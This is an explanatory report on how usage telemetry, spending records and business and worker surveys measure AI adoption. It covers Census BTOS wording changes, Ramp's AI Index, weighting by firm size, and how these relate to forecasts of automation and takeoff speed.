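# What usage logs and business surveys show about the pace of AI automation

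## What do forecasters want to know, and what can usage data and surveys measure?

AI automation is the transfer of work from people to artificial intelligence. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, discussion of AI automation has mostly concerned large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, translate, analyse documents and produce code. Many of these models now also run as agents, which operate other software and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

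Official figures for output and employment are slow to reflect a new technology and are affected by many other forces, so researchers have turned to more direct data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills, counts how many of its business customers buy AI products. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, publish statistics on how customers use their products.

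Forecasters use these data to estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and how quickly the world will change after that. They would ideally have a single series, going back several years, that measures how much human work AI does and how much faster people work as a result, but nobody publishes one. The existing data measure how many people use AI, how much work they hand over to it, or how much faster they work, and any of these can rise while the others do not.

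### From capability to jobs

Several steps lie between an AI system that can do a task and a change in employment. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) arranges the first four as nested layers: what AI could technically do, what existing tools make available, what workers actually use, and what they commit to AI. Changes in output and jobs come after these.

According to *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a model that could only talk saved little time on matching a bank statement against an accounting ledger, while an agent with access to both systems completes the task from end to end. The capability exists, but an accountant has access only if the employer buys such an agent and connects it to the bank and the ledger. The accountant may then use it for months while still checking every line. Delegation starts when the accountant lets the agent finish alone. If the books close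 two days sooner, output has changed, but the firm may still employ as many accountants as before, because accountants can spend the freed hours on work that nobody had time for.

Much of the work that language models could in theory speed up does not appear in usage data. Anthropic compared its usage data with ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. By those ratings, models could do so for 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Both figures are probably too low today, because the ratings are based on the models of early 2023 and Claude is only one of several products that these workers use. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the reasons for it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks all slow the adoption of feasible uses. For example, the ratings class authorising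 drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

The last steps are the hardest to predict. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) argues that the most important effects may come from firms reorganising their work, which could reduce the need for some support functions and increase the need for oversight and validation. An increase in AI use therefore does not show whether employment in a given occupation will rise or fall.

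### Where the data sit on the chain

Firm surveys measure AI use at the level of the business, with one respondent answering for everyone. Worker surveys measure it person by person, and some also measure how often people use AI. Both can include people who do not use AI, but vendors' records cannot.

Usage telemetry means the records that software or payment systems create automatically when somebody uses or buys AI. Spending records are one kind, and they mainly measure access. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes Ramp's adoption share as the percentage of businesses that paid for an AI product in a given period. Spending records also capture purchases that a department makes on its own, a strength that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) emphasises, but they miss free accounts.

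Vendor account logs also measure use and its volume. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) followed organisations with a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace week by week, counting messages and active users and measuring how much text the models produced. Their data exclude personal accounts, other subscription plans, rival developers' products and use through the API, the interface by which a company's own software calls a model.

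Conversation data, which are samples of exchanges that a classifier sorts by task and style of use, come closest to measuring delegation, but the evidence is still indirect. Lee and colleagues point out that one task may span several sessions and that a prompt takes little commitment, so the same log entry could reflect a casual experiment or real reliance. They instead studied roughly 888,000 instruction files that people had written for their agents and published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Writing such a file shows a deliberate decision to hand a task over. But the contributors are mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, and the files do not record how often anyone runs them.

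None of these instruments measures output or jobs. For those, researchers need national accounts, payroll records and labour force surveys.

### The vocabulary

In *From the firm- to the application-level*, a review of 44 recent studies, Castellacci (2026) notes that researchers describe firms as adopting, using or investing in AI almost interchangeably and rarely state which of these their data record. The definitions below distinguish these quantities.

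- *Adoption* is any use of AI in a given period, and the adoption rate is the share of firms or workers with such use. An architect who asked a chatbot one work question last week counts as an adopter.
- *Intensity of use* is the amount of AI that a user or firm uses, in hours, sessions, spending per employee or tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). Two architects may both be adopters although one sends two messages a week and the other sixty a day.
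- *Automation* means that the user hands over a task with little further input. In the median session that produces a blog post in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the user writes a single prompt.
- *Augmentation* means that a person works through the task together with the AI. Anthropic (2026) found 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median conversation that produces a blog post in its chat and office products.
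- *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could affect, and *observed exposure* is the share that already appears in usage data. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which gives augmentation half the weight of automation, is 75% for computer programmers and zero for cooks.
- *Uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's speed or the value of what the worker produces. A programmer who needs four hours for a job that used to take six has a speed uplift of 1.5.
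- A *leading indicator* is a measure that reliably changes before the outcome it is used to predict. Building permits, for example, usually rise before housing construction does.

### Two senses of takeoff speed

Forecasters often describe the pace of change as takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from automating a large part of AI research, or of the economy, to far exceeding human ability. The classic definition is the time from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work, to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, in the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers both terms slippery and prefers to measure changes in the outside world, such as progress in physical technology or economic output.

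The first sense concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Models write code and help with experiments, the experiments lead to better models, and the better models take over more of the research. On the fast view that Cotra describes, this loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months of AI research being fully automated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The group gives the most weight to coding uplift when it forecasts the date of this milestone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates timelines from takeoff. Timelines are the time until AI automates AI research, and takeoff is the period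 that follows.

Faster coding speeds up only part of research. METR (2026) models a researcher's output Y with a standard production function, Y = C^β × N^(1−β), where C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of everything else the researcher produces, and β is the share of working time spent on coding. The researcher's uplift is output with AI divided by output before AI. If AI doubles C and leaves N unchanged, a researcher who codes half the time has an uplift of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Progress in the field may speed up by even less, because experiments also need computer chips.

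The second sense concerns AI that spreads through the economy. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the acceleration will come from this spread. Epoch AI estimates that spending on research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends some 20 times more on all labour than on research labour. There is therefore far more to gain from replacing labour outside research. The argument also assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold back the research loop. That depends on how far clever ideas can make up for missing experiments, and Epoch AI concedes that no good estimate of this exists. If ideas can largely replace experiments, AI could improve very quickly while surveys of ordinary offices show little change.

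One number can rarely inform both debates, partly because they concern different people. The companies that build the leading models are a tiny part of any national sample. Once every engineer at such a company uses AI, its adoption rate cannot rise further, however much its research speeds up. Most studies of exposure also rely on O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, and Epoch AI finds its descriptions too coarse to separate the parts of an AI engineer's job. Conversely, a large uplift among those engineers is little evidence about hospitals, where privacy rules and old software may determine the pace of automation.

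People can disagree about what usage data show, even when the data come from the right companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, summarises a workshop on the automation of AI research. Some observers there took the present use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### One firm, five readings

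A hypothetical firm of 100 people makes pumps. Its finance director fills in a government survey that includes the question of whether the business uses AI in producing goods or services, the wording of the US census survey until November 2025. The machinists build the pumps without AI, so the director answers no. In a separate poll, 40 of the 100 employees say they use AI for work. Thirty-five of them each have three short chats a day on free personal accounts, about ten minutes in total, mostly to draft emails. The other five maintain the ordering software, and each runs coding agents for seven hours a day in three long sessions. The firm uses its company card to pay for two subscriptions for these five, one to a chat assistant and one to a coding agent.

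| Instrument | Reading | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm survey | No | Does the business make its products with AI? |
| Worker survey | 40 of 100 | How many employees use AI at work at all? |
| Spending records | Two subscriptions | Does the company pay for AI? |
| Vendor account logs | Five people, agents running all day | How heavily do people use the accounts that the company bought? |
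| Conversation data | 15 of 120 daily sessions handed over | How do users divide the work with the AI? |

Every reading is correct. The conversation row assumes that a single developer supplies all the tools and can sample every session, and even then its result depends on whether use is counted in sessions or hours. The 15 agent sessions are one eighth of all sessions, but the five people who run them account for 35 of the roughly 41 hours of AI use a day, or six sevenths. Survey results also depend on weighting. If the questionnaire asked about AI in any part of the business, the director would answer yes, and an employment-weighted statistic would count all 100 people as working at an adopting firm, including the 60 who never use AI.

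If five of the email writers also start running agents, the worker survey still shows 40 users, the firm survey still shows a no, and the card still shows two subscriptions, although the bill may grow. Only the account logs and the conversation data change much. Nothing in the table shows whether the firm ships more pumps.

Real data have the same features. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025, in which about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds in Census data that workers can use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI without their workers using it. The second pattern also appears in Europe, where *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026)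 attributes it to AI in back-office systems that employees never see. Adoption rates also miss growth in use among existing adopters. ChatGPT Enterprise's token output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to organisations that were already customers in June 2025.

### Four tests for a usage figure

1. Whom do the data cover? Selection bias arises when the people or firms in the data differ from those the claim is about. Computer and mathematical occupations supply roughly 30% of the respondents in Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users but only 4% of US employment.
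2. Does the definition stay the same? A new question, sample or classifier can produce a series break, a jump in the statistic without any change in the world. The census survey had one when its question changed in November 2025. Products change too: Anthropic reports that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because so much of the work now runs through agents.
3. Has anyone checked the figure against something independent? *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* scores companies' annual reports for AI use and compares the scores with the census survey, industry by industry, for a correlation of 0.76. This supports the ranking of industries, though not the level of adoption in any of them. Independence also has a financial side. Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz publish two of the most-cited surveys of business spending on AI, and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* notes that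 the first is an investor in Anthropic and the second in OpenAI.
4. How early does the figure move? Anthropic describes its usage measures as "a leading indicator" of AI's potential economic impact. To deserve the name, they have to change before output or employment does, and do so reliably, which takes several years of both kinds of data to establish.

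## How many businesses use AI, and why do surveys give such different answers?

In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 25.0% of US businesses with employees reported using AI between 19 October and 1 November 2026, the latest figure in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. Other sources give much higher figures. Ramp's payment records show more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and surveys of workers and executives had already reached 41% and 78%, respectively, in November 2025. Much of the difference disappears when the figures count the same thing. The remaining gap suggests that a yes in the Census survey means something closer to deliberate use by the business than to any use inside it.

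### How the Census survey works

The Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. Every two weeks it contacts one panel by email and post, so it contacts each panel every twelve weeks. A business stays in the sample for a year and receives four or five questionnaires. The survey is meant to represent all nonfarm businesses with paid employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, which leaves out self-employed people with no employees.

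The U.S. Census Bureau collects answers over two weeks, and its AI question covers the two weeks before that. Answers collected between 5 and 18 October 2026, for example, describe 21 September to 4 October. Some published figures are dated by the collection period and others by the period the answers describe. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) dates the national rate of 19.8% to 3 May, while Kent Applied lists the same figure under 19 April.

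Participation is voluntary, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, and the bureau selects businesses by the tax number under which they employ people. Each invitation contains one login, so one person usually answers for the whole business. About one in ten invited businesses responds, which meant roughly 20,000 answers per survey at the end of 2025. The answers match the population fairly well by size: firms with fewer than 50 employees supply about 90% of them and make up 95% of all firms. However, businesses willing to fill in an official questionnaire may still use software differently from the others.

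Successive readings come from different panels of businesses, so they move for reasons unrelated to AI. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between the readings for 25 January and 8 February 2026. In health care and social assistance, it fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, then returned to 21.8% two weeks later. It is very unlikely that one in seven of the businesses using AI in that sector stopped for two weeks.

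Analysts therefore average several surveys, but even averages can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed the rate for firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later. The Census Bureau had by then introduced a broader question, and under it the rate for firms of that size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

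### Three versions of one question

From September 2023 the bureau asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?", followed by bracketed examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. Allen explains that the survey's designers chose the narrow wording to capture significant use and exclude incidental use.

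On 17 November 2025 the bureau replaced the last few words of the question, so that it read "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" The examples stayed the same. The measured rate rose from about 10% to about 17%, although nothing suggests that businesses changed their behaviour that month.

The size of the jump depended on what a business sells. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 47% in professional services, which includes law and consulting firms, and by 159% in manufacturing. A consultant who drafts a client's report with AI was already using it to produce a service, so they could answer yes to the old question. The pump maker described earlier, whose machinists worked without AI, would have switched from no to yes. The new wording also changed how adoption appeared to vary with business size. Under the old question, the highest rates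 were among the largest businesses and those with one to four employees. Under the new one, the smallest businesses have rates similar to those of others with fewer than 20 employees and clearly lower than those of large businesses.

The bureau changed the question again for the collection that began on 19 October 2026, after President Trump renamed the technology by executive order. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Its examples used to name technologies and now describe uses, such as forecasting, pricing and generative tools for marketing or coding.

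The headline rate of AI use hardly changed, from 24.6% in the last reading with the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0% with the new one. Two effects may have cancelled out, since concrete examples could prompt more people to say yes while an unfamiliar name could make others less likely to. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose to 13.9% after the change, but nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

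Among survey readings that share a question wording, AI adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of about two fifths. The apparent two-and-a-half-fold rise, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 25.0% in autumn 2026, compares answers to differently worded questions. Steadier averages over full twelve-week cycles, in which every panel answers once, rose from 17.9% to 18.9%, 20.8% and then 23.3%. The increase between cycles grew from 1.0 to 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points, so adoption sped up during 2026.

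### What European firms show about the wording

For about two years before the bureau changed its question, economists tried to explain why surveys of workers and businesses gave such different results. Between 35% and 40% of workers said they used AI on the job, but only 5% to 7% of businesses reported using it in the Census survey. Some early papers cited the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms. Other economists suspected that employees were using it without their employers' knowledge.

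The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the difference between survey results to measurement and uses European data to test this. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, including speech and image recognition, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. It also asks what they use AI for, so the European data include both a broad measure and a narrow one like the old American question.

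Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production processes. The most common use is marketing and sales (35%), followed by organising business processes (31%) and accounting (23%). Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production, and countries with a higher share on one measure tend to have a higher share on the other. In early 2025 about 7% of US firms used AI in production, a higher rate than in any European country except Austria and Sweden. If the European relationship between the two measures held in the US, 34% of US firms would have been using AI for any purpose, about the same share as in the Netherlands.

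The November 2025 rewording tested the prediction, and the actual rate was 17%. The shortfall is larger than the gap between the earlier prediction and 17%, because the US production rate had grown to 10% by October, and the European relationship predicts 45.4% for that rate. The relationship implied a rise of about 35 points, but the rate rose 7 points with the new wording, about a fifth as much.

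The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but the St. Louis Fed economists found that removing such firms from the Census data does little to explain the remaining gap. They find it more plausible that a list of named technologies reminds people of uses that a single general question does not. The Census Bureau also found higher rates when it added longer lists of technologies or business functions to its survey.

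The prediction may also be too high. The US rate is near the top of the European range, so the estimate depends on a few countries. American firms may also have read "producing goods or services" more broadly than European firms read "production processes". More than a fifth of US professional services firms said yes to the old question. If some of them were counting work that a European firm would classify as marketing or administration, multiplying their answers by the European ratio counts that work twice.

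The Census Bureau found uses of AI that its narrow question had missed when it added a supplement on 15 business functions to its survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered. Bonney and colleagues find that 52% of the firms with AI use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Production is among the functions where firms use it least, as in Europe.

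### Counting firms or counting workers

About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mainly reflects small businesses.

The share of firms that use AI can be much lower than the share of workers whose employer uses it when large firms are more likely to adopt it. Suppose 90 firms have 5 employees each and 16% of them use AI, while 10 firms have 200 employees each and 37% of them use it. On average, 14.4 of the small firms and 3.7 of the large ones use AI, or 18% of all 100 firms. These adopters employ 72 and 740 people respectively, or 812 of the 2,450 workers, which is 33%.

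Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI themselves. That share would be 17% if half the staff at the adopting firms used AI, and about 3% if a tenth did.

Survey data show the same pattern. During the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, and the share rose to 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment. Rates among very large firms in information, professional services and finance reached 50% to 60%. For the autumn of 2026, combining Willison's rates for each size class with the employment shares in Allen's note gives a rough employment-weighted estimate of about 34%. The true figure is probably higher, because adoption appears to keep rising with size within the top class.

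Weighting cannot explain the 78% rate of AI use in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among executives. The survey had 1,032 responses in November 2025. Allen considers the mix of firms an important reason for the gap with the Census figure, because firms with 250 or more employees supply 27% of the executive survey's responses and 2% of the Census survey's. But weighting by employment raises the Census rate only to 32%. Even the largest size class in the Census data had a rate of only 37% in spring 2026, so no weighting by firm size could raise the overall rate above that. The executive survey's own rate falls only to 69% when each responding firm counts equally.

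Differences in how surveys define AI explain some of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed asked executives about seven categories of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it had any of them. The share using large language models to generate text is 54%. Executives in Britain, Germany and Australia answered the same questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms across the four countries use AI, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives a range from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

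### How much of the worker gap is left

The best source for workers is the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative survey with 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter. Its main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, about 41% of workers said yes, almost 10 percentage points more than a year earlier. The old Census question put the share of firms using AI at about 10% at the time. The supplement can be used to explain the gap between these figures step by step.

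| Measure, late 2025 to early 2026 | Share | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 10% | |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | +8 points |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | +14 points |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | 41% | +9 points |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 0 |

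By this estimate, the bureau's narrow question about production, which it replaced in November 2025, accounts for about a quarter of the original 31-point gap. Weighting accounts for nearly half, and the last 9 points come from asking about workers' tasks instead of business functions. These shares would change somewhat if the steps came in a different order. The St. Louis Fed economists are right that differences in measurement explain most of the gap, but the narrow question explains less of it than their account suggests.

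The last two rows both give 41%, but they can hardly both be right. The fourth row includes a firm if any of its workers use AI, so the weighted share of such firms should be well above the share of workers who use AI, just as 33% was above 17% in the example with the 100 firms. Both could equal 41% only if practically every employee of those firms used AI and hardly anyone elsewhere did.

One of the surveys must therefore be off, and the answers from large firms suggest it is the Census survey. In hotels and restaurants, where few people work at a desk, 21% of workers say they use generative AI for their job. If that holds at a restaurant company with 250 employees, the chance that none of them uses it is practically zero. Yet in October 2026 only 41% of all firms of that size answered yes to the Census question. Respondents evidently don't understand it as asking whether anyone in the business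 uses AI. Allen suggests that after years of the older, stricter wording, they may be used to thinking of substantial use.

In the supplement, respondents at 23% of firms reported that workers use AI in their tasks, but only 18% reported that the firm uses AI in a business function. At least 5% of firms thus have workers who use AI even though the firm did not report using it in a business function.

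The executive survey fits the worker survey better, though not perfectly. If 54% of the workforce is at firms that use language models and 41% of workers use generative AI, then about three quarters of the employees at those firms use it. That is a high share, and the worker survey's estimates may be somewhat high. It found that 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, up from about 9% a year before. Allen cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 in which 8% of workers used AI every day.

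The surveys agree much better on which industries lead. Allen's figures for the end of 2025 put the same three sectors on top whether one counts firms or workers:

| Sector | Firms that use AI (Census) | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
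| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 21% |

The worker rate is about twice the firm rate in the top three and almost four times as high in wholesale trade. The gap may be larger in wholesale trade because staff use chatbots for office work that the owner does not regard as part of the business.

### Answers that respondents cannot give

In the last four surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of businesses answered "do not know" when asked about AI use. The reported usage rate of 18% counts them as if they were non-users. Leaving them out would have raised the rate to about 20%, and even if all of them had used AI, it would have been no higher than 29%. Allen concludes that this gap in knowledge is probably not the main reason the surveys differ.

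That calculation covers only respondents who say they don't know. An office manager who has never seen a colleague use a chatbot will confidently answer no. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to describe their firm's use of AI, but executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a firm might have kept quiet about AI because of data security worries. Allen notes that leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, which would raise the executive survey's estimate.

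AI built into other products is even harder to count. Machine learning can be part of specialised software without the user's knowledge, as the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out, and such users will tell a survey that they do not use AI. The Census Bureau defines AI broadly, as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and its examples include text analytics and image processing. A plumber whose bookkeeping program reads photographed receipts uses AI by that definition, but would probably answer no. The worker survey largely avoids this problem by naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, but it misses other kinds of AI. The broader Census definition is another reason to expect the Census rate to be higher than the worker survey's, but it is much lower.

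### What a yes leaves out

A single use of AI is enough for a firm to answer yes, so firms with more employees are more likely to do so. If each employee has a 5% chance of using AI in a given fortnight, independently of the others, a firm of 5 people has a 23% chance of having at least one user, and a firm of 200 is almost certain to have one, even though employees at both firms are equally likely to use AI. Higher rates among large firms therefore do not show that their work has changed more.

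In the supplement, 57% of firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, the most common task is writing or editing, at 85%, while 50% use it to search for information and 47% to analyse documents. Of these firms, 65% confine it to three or fewer tasks. Two thirds of firms that use AI say it only assists people with existing tasks. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced a small number.

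Users differ even more in how often they use AI than in how widely they use it. Among workers in the Real-Time Population Survey in November 2025, 41% used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Among executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35% typically used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Across the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied, more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

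## What do spending and account records add to the surveys?

A survey answer depends on what the respondent knows and how they read the question. Payment and account records avoid both problems, but they cover only the customers of the company that keeps them. The best-known spending series is the Ramp AI Index. In 2026 the St. Louis Fed added 14 data series from it to FRED, its public economic database, according to the FRED Blog.

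### How Ramp counts an adopter

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for expenses, bills, procurement and bookkeeping. When a customer pays a supplier through Ramp, Ramp sees the supplier's name and often a receipt or invoice. Its models extract the text of each line from these documents, according to its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). LPL's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* explains that a business counts as an adopter if a supplier's name or a line on a bill shows that it paid for an AI product. The index is the share of businesses that count as adopters.

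Individual invoice lines matter because one supplier may sell many things. A Google invoice can cover data storage, office software and the use of Google's AI models. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that Google's measured adoption rose from between 1% and 2% to about 4% when Ramp improved its detection of payments for those models in late 2025. The new method accounted for most of that rise.

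| Month | Ramp AI Index | Census rate around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45% | 17% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 18.9% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 22% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25% |

The index was flat in November 2025, which Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributed to the fading effect of earlier improvements in AI models. It then rose more than 5 points by March. The July figure comes from TechInformed and the October figure from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

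The July figure of 56% is inconsistent with the later ones. Kharazian reports gains of 0.66 points in September and 1 point in October, which puts August at about 55.1%. Adoption also grew in August, so July must have been lower, and Ramp has evidently revised its July figure downwards. Ramp's sample covered more than 50,000 businesses in the spring and Ramp now reports more than 85,000, so some of the rise since March may come from new customers who already used AI.

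The two series also differ in pace. The Census rate rose faster as 2026 went on, while Ramp's index gained more per month in the spring than in September or October.

### Why Ramp's figure is so much higher

Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses. They also differ in how they are funded. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that 80% of venture-backed businesses on Ramp paid for AI in spring 2026, and attributes the high rate to investors who push their companies to use the latest tools.

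A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of customers could matter. Suppose that, along with 80% of venture-backed firms, 64% of private-equity-backed firms and 45% of all other firms paid for AI. If 20% of customers were venture-backed, 10% private-equity-backed and 70% neither, the overall rate would be 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 64 + 0.70 × 45, or 54%. Firms with either kind of investor are rare in the whole economy. If each kind made up 1% of firms, the same three rates would give 46%, which is 8 points lower but still more than twice the Census figure of 18.9%.

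The conclusion does not depend on the invented numbers. If venture funding alone explained the gap, the rate among all other Ramp customers would equal the Census rate. Venture-backed firms would then have to make up 52% of the customer base to bring the overall rate to 50.4%. That is hard to believe, because Ramp's customers include restaurants, builders and family farms.

Differences in industry and firm size do not fully explain the gap between the Ramp and Census figures either. In March 2026, 28% of the hotels and restaurants on Ramp paid for AI, while 8% of such firms reported using it in the Census survey at the end of 2025. Among finance firms, the two rates were 68% and 30%. In the spring, 37% of the largest firms in the Census data reported using AI, so even a sample made up entirely of large firms would fall short of Ramp's figure.

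Payment records from broader groups of businesses show adoption rates much closer to the Census figure. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments to AI services from the Chase accounts of 4.6 million small businesses between 2019 and 2025. By the end of 2025, 17.7% had adopted a paid AI service, compared with 46.6% in Ramp's index that December. Intuit's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) found that 12% of US businesses with observed payment records paid for a dedicated AI tool at any time between 2021 and 2025.

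Some of this difference may arise because Chase (2026), in its monthly figures, identifies AI purchases from the description and amount of a card transaction, which will miss AI that appears only as a line on an invoice. But the size of the difference suggests that much of the gap between Ramp and the Census is selection bias that funding, industry and size do not capture. For example, a restaurant owner who has moved the accounts to a new software platform is probably more willing to pay for a chatbot than a similar owner who has not.

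Ramp's other omissions would make its figure too low. The index excludes free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI features that come with other software, such as Gemini in Google's office products. The Census question in principle covers all of these, so adding them to Ramp's index would widen the gap between the two figures.

By contrast, Ramp's low bar for counting a firm as an adopter raises its rate. If one marketing manager at a firm of 300 buys a $20 subscription on a company card, Ramp counts the firm, while its finance director may tell the Census Bureau that the business does not use AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's interviews about its old question, in which some respondents first said no and then described using AI in hiring, accounting or project management. The Census survey therefore probably misses some use, but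 Ramp's rate is a poor estimate of how much.

### When the share stops being informative

In June 2026 Ramp shifted its focus from counting adopters to measuring spending per employee. It explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index was in the mid-fifties at the time, but the change was still a good idea because an adoption rate becomes less informative well before it reaches 100%.

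Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve. If p is the share of firms that have adopted, the monthly change in p is r × p × (1 − p), where r is the speed of diffusion. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because few firms are left to adopt. With r fixed at 0.2, the share rises by 5 points a month at 50%, 3.2 points at 80%, just under 1 point at 95% and 0.2 points at 99%. At 95%, doubling r would add less than one extra point a month, and sampling noise alone has moved successive Census readings by more than that. Among Ramp's own employees, 99.5% use AI, so that rate can rise by at most half a point.

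This formula does not explain why the index slowed in late summer, because it predicts almost the same monthly gain at 57% as at 50%. Saturation would explain the slowdown only if a large minority of Ramp's customers never intend to buy AI separately, perhaps because free or bundled versions are enough for them.

The share of businesses paying for AI also doesn't measure how their spending changes after the first purchase. Ramp reports that businesses' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, while the share paying for AI rose from 35% to about 50%. If the spending figure covers a stable group of customers, the number of adopters grew by a factor of about 1.4 and spending per adopter by a factor of nearly 3.

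### Spending per employee

In the summer of 2026, the top 1% of adopters spent a median of $7,401 per employee a month on AI, about 620 times the $12 that the median adopter spent. By October, Kharazian put the figure at $10,200 for the top 1%, $801 for the top 10% and $16.32 for the median firm.

Spending at the median firm rose by 37% between the first figures published for July and those for October, about as fast as spending in the top 1%, so the ratio between the two stayed at about 625 to 1. Kharazian describes growth at the median as relatively sluggish, which is true in dollars.

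Spending per employee is only a loose measure of how much a firm's staff use AI, because it can also include the AI that runs the firm's products. TechInformed notes that Ramp's definition of AI spending includes subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented computing infrastructure. If a start-up with ten employees sells an app that calls a language model every time one of its 50,000 customers presses a button, its token bill per employee will be very large even if the staff write all their code without AI. Venture-backed businesses spend a median of $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at private-equity-backed firms, and such products may account for some of the difference.

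Firm size distorts the figure in another way. Businesses with fewer than 25 employees spend a median of $23 per employee, compared with $3 at those with 100 or more. A single $20 subscription amounts to $10 per employee at a firm of two and 10 cents at a firm of 200.

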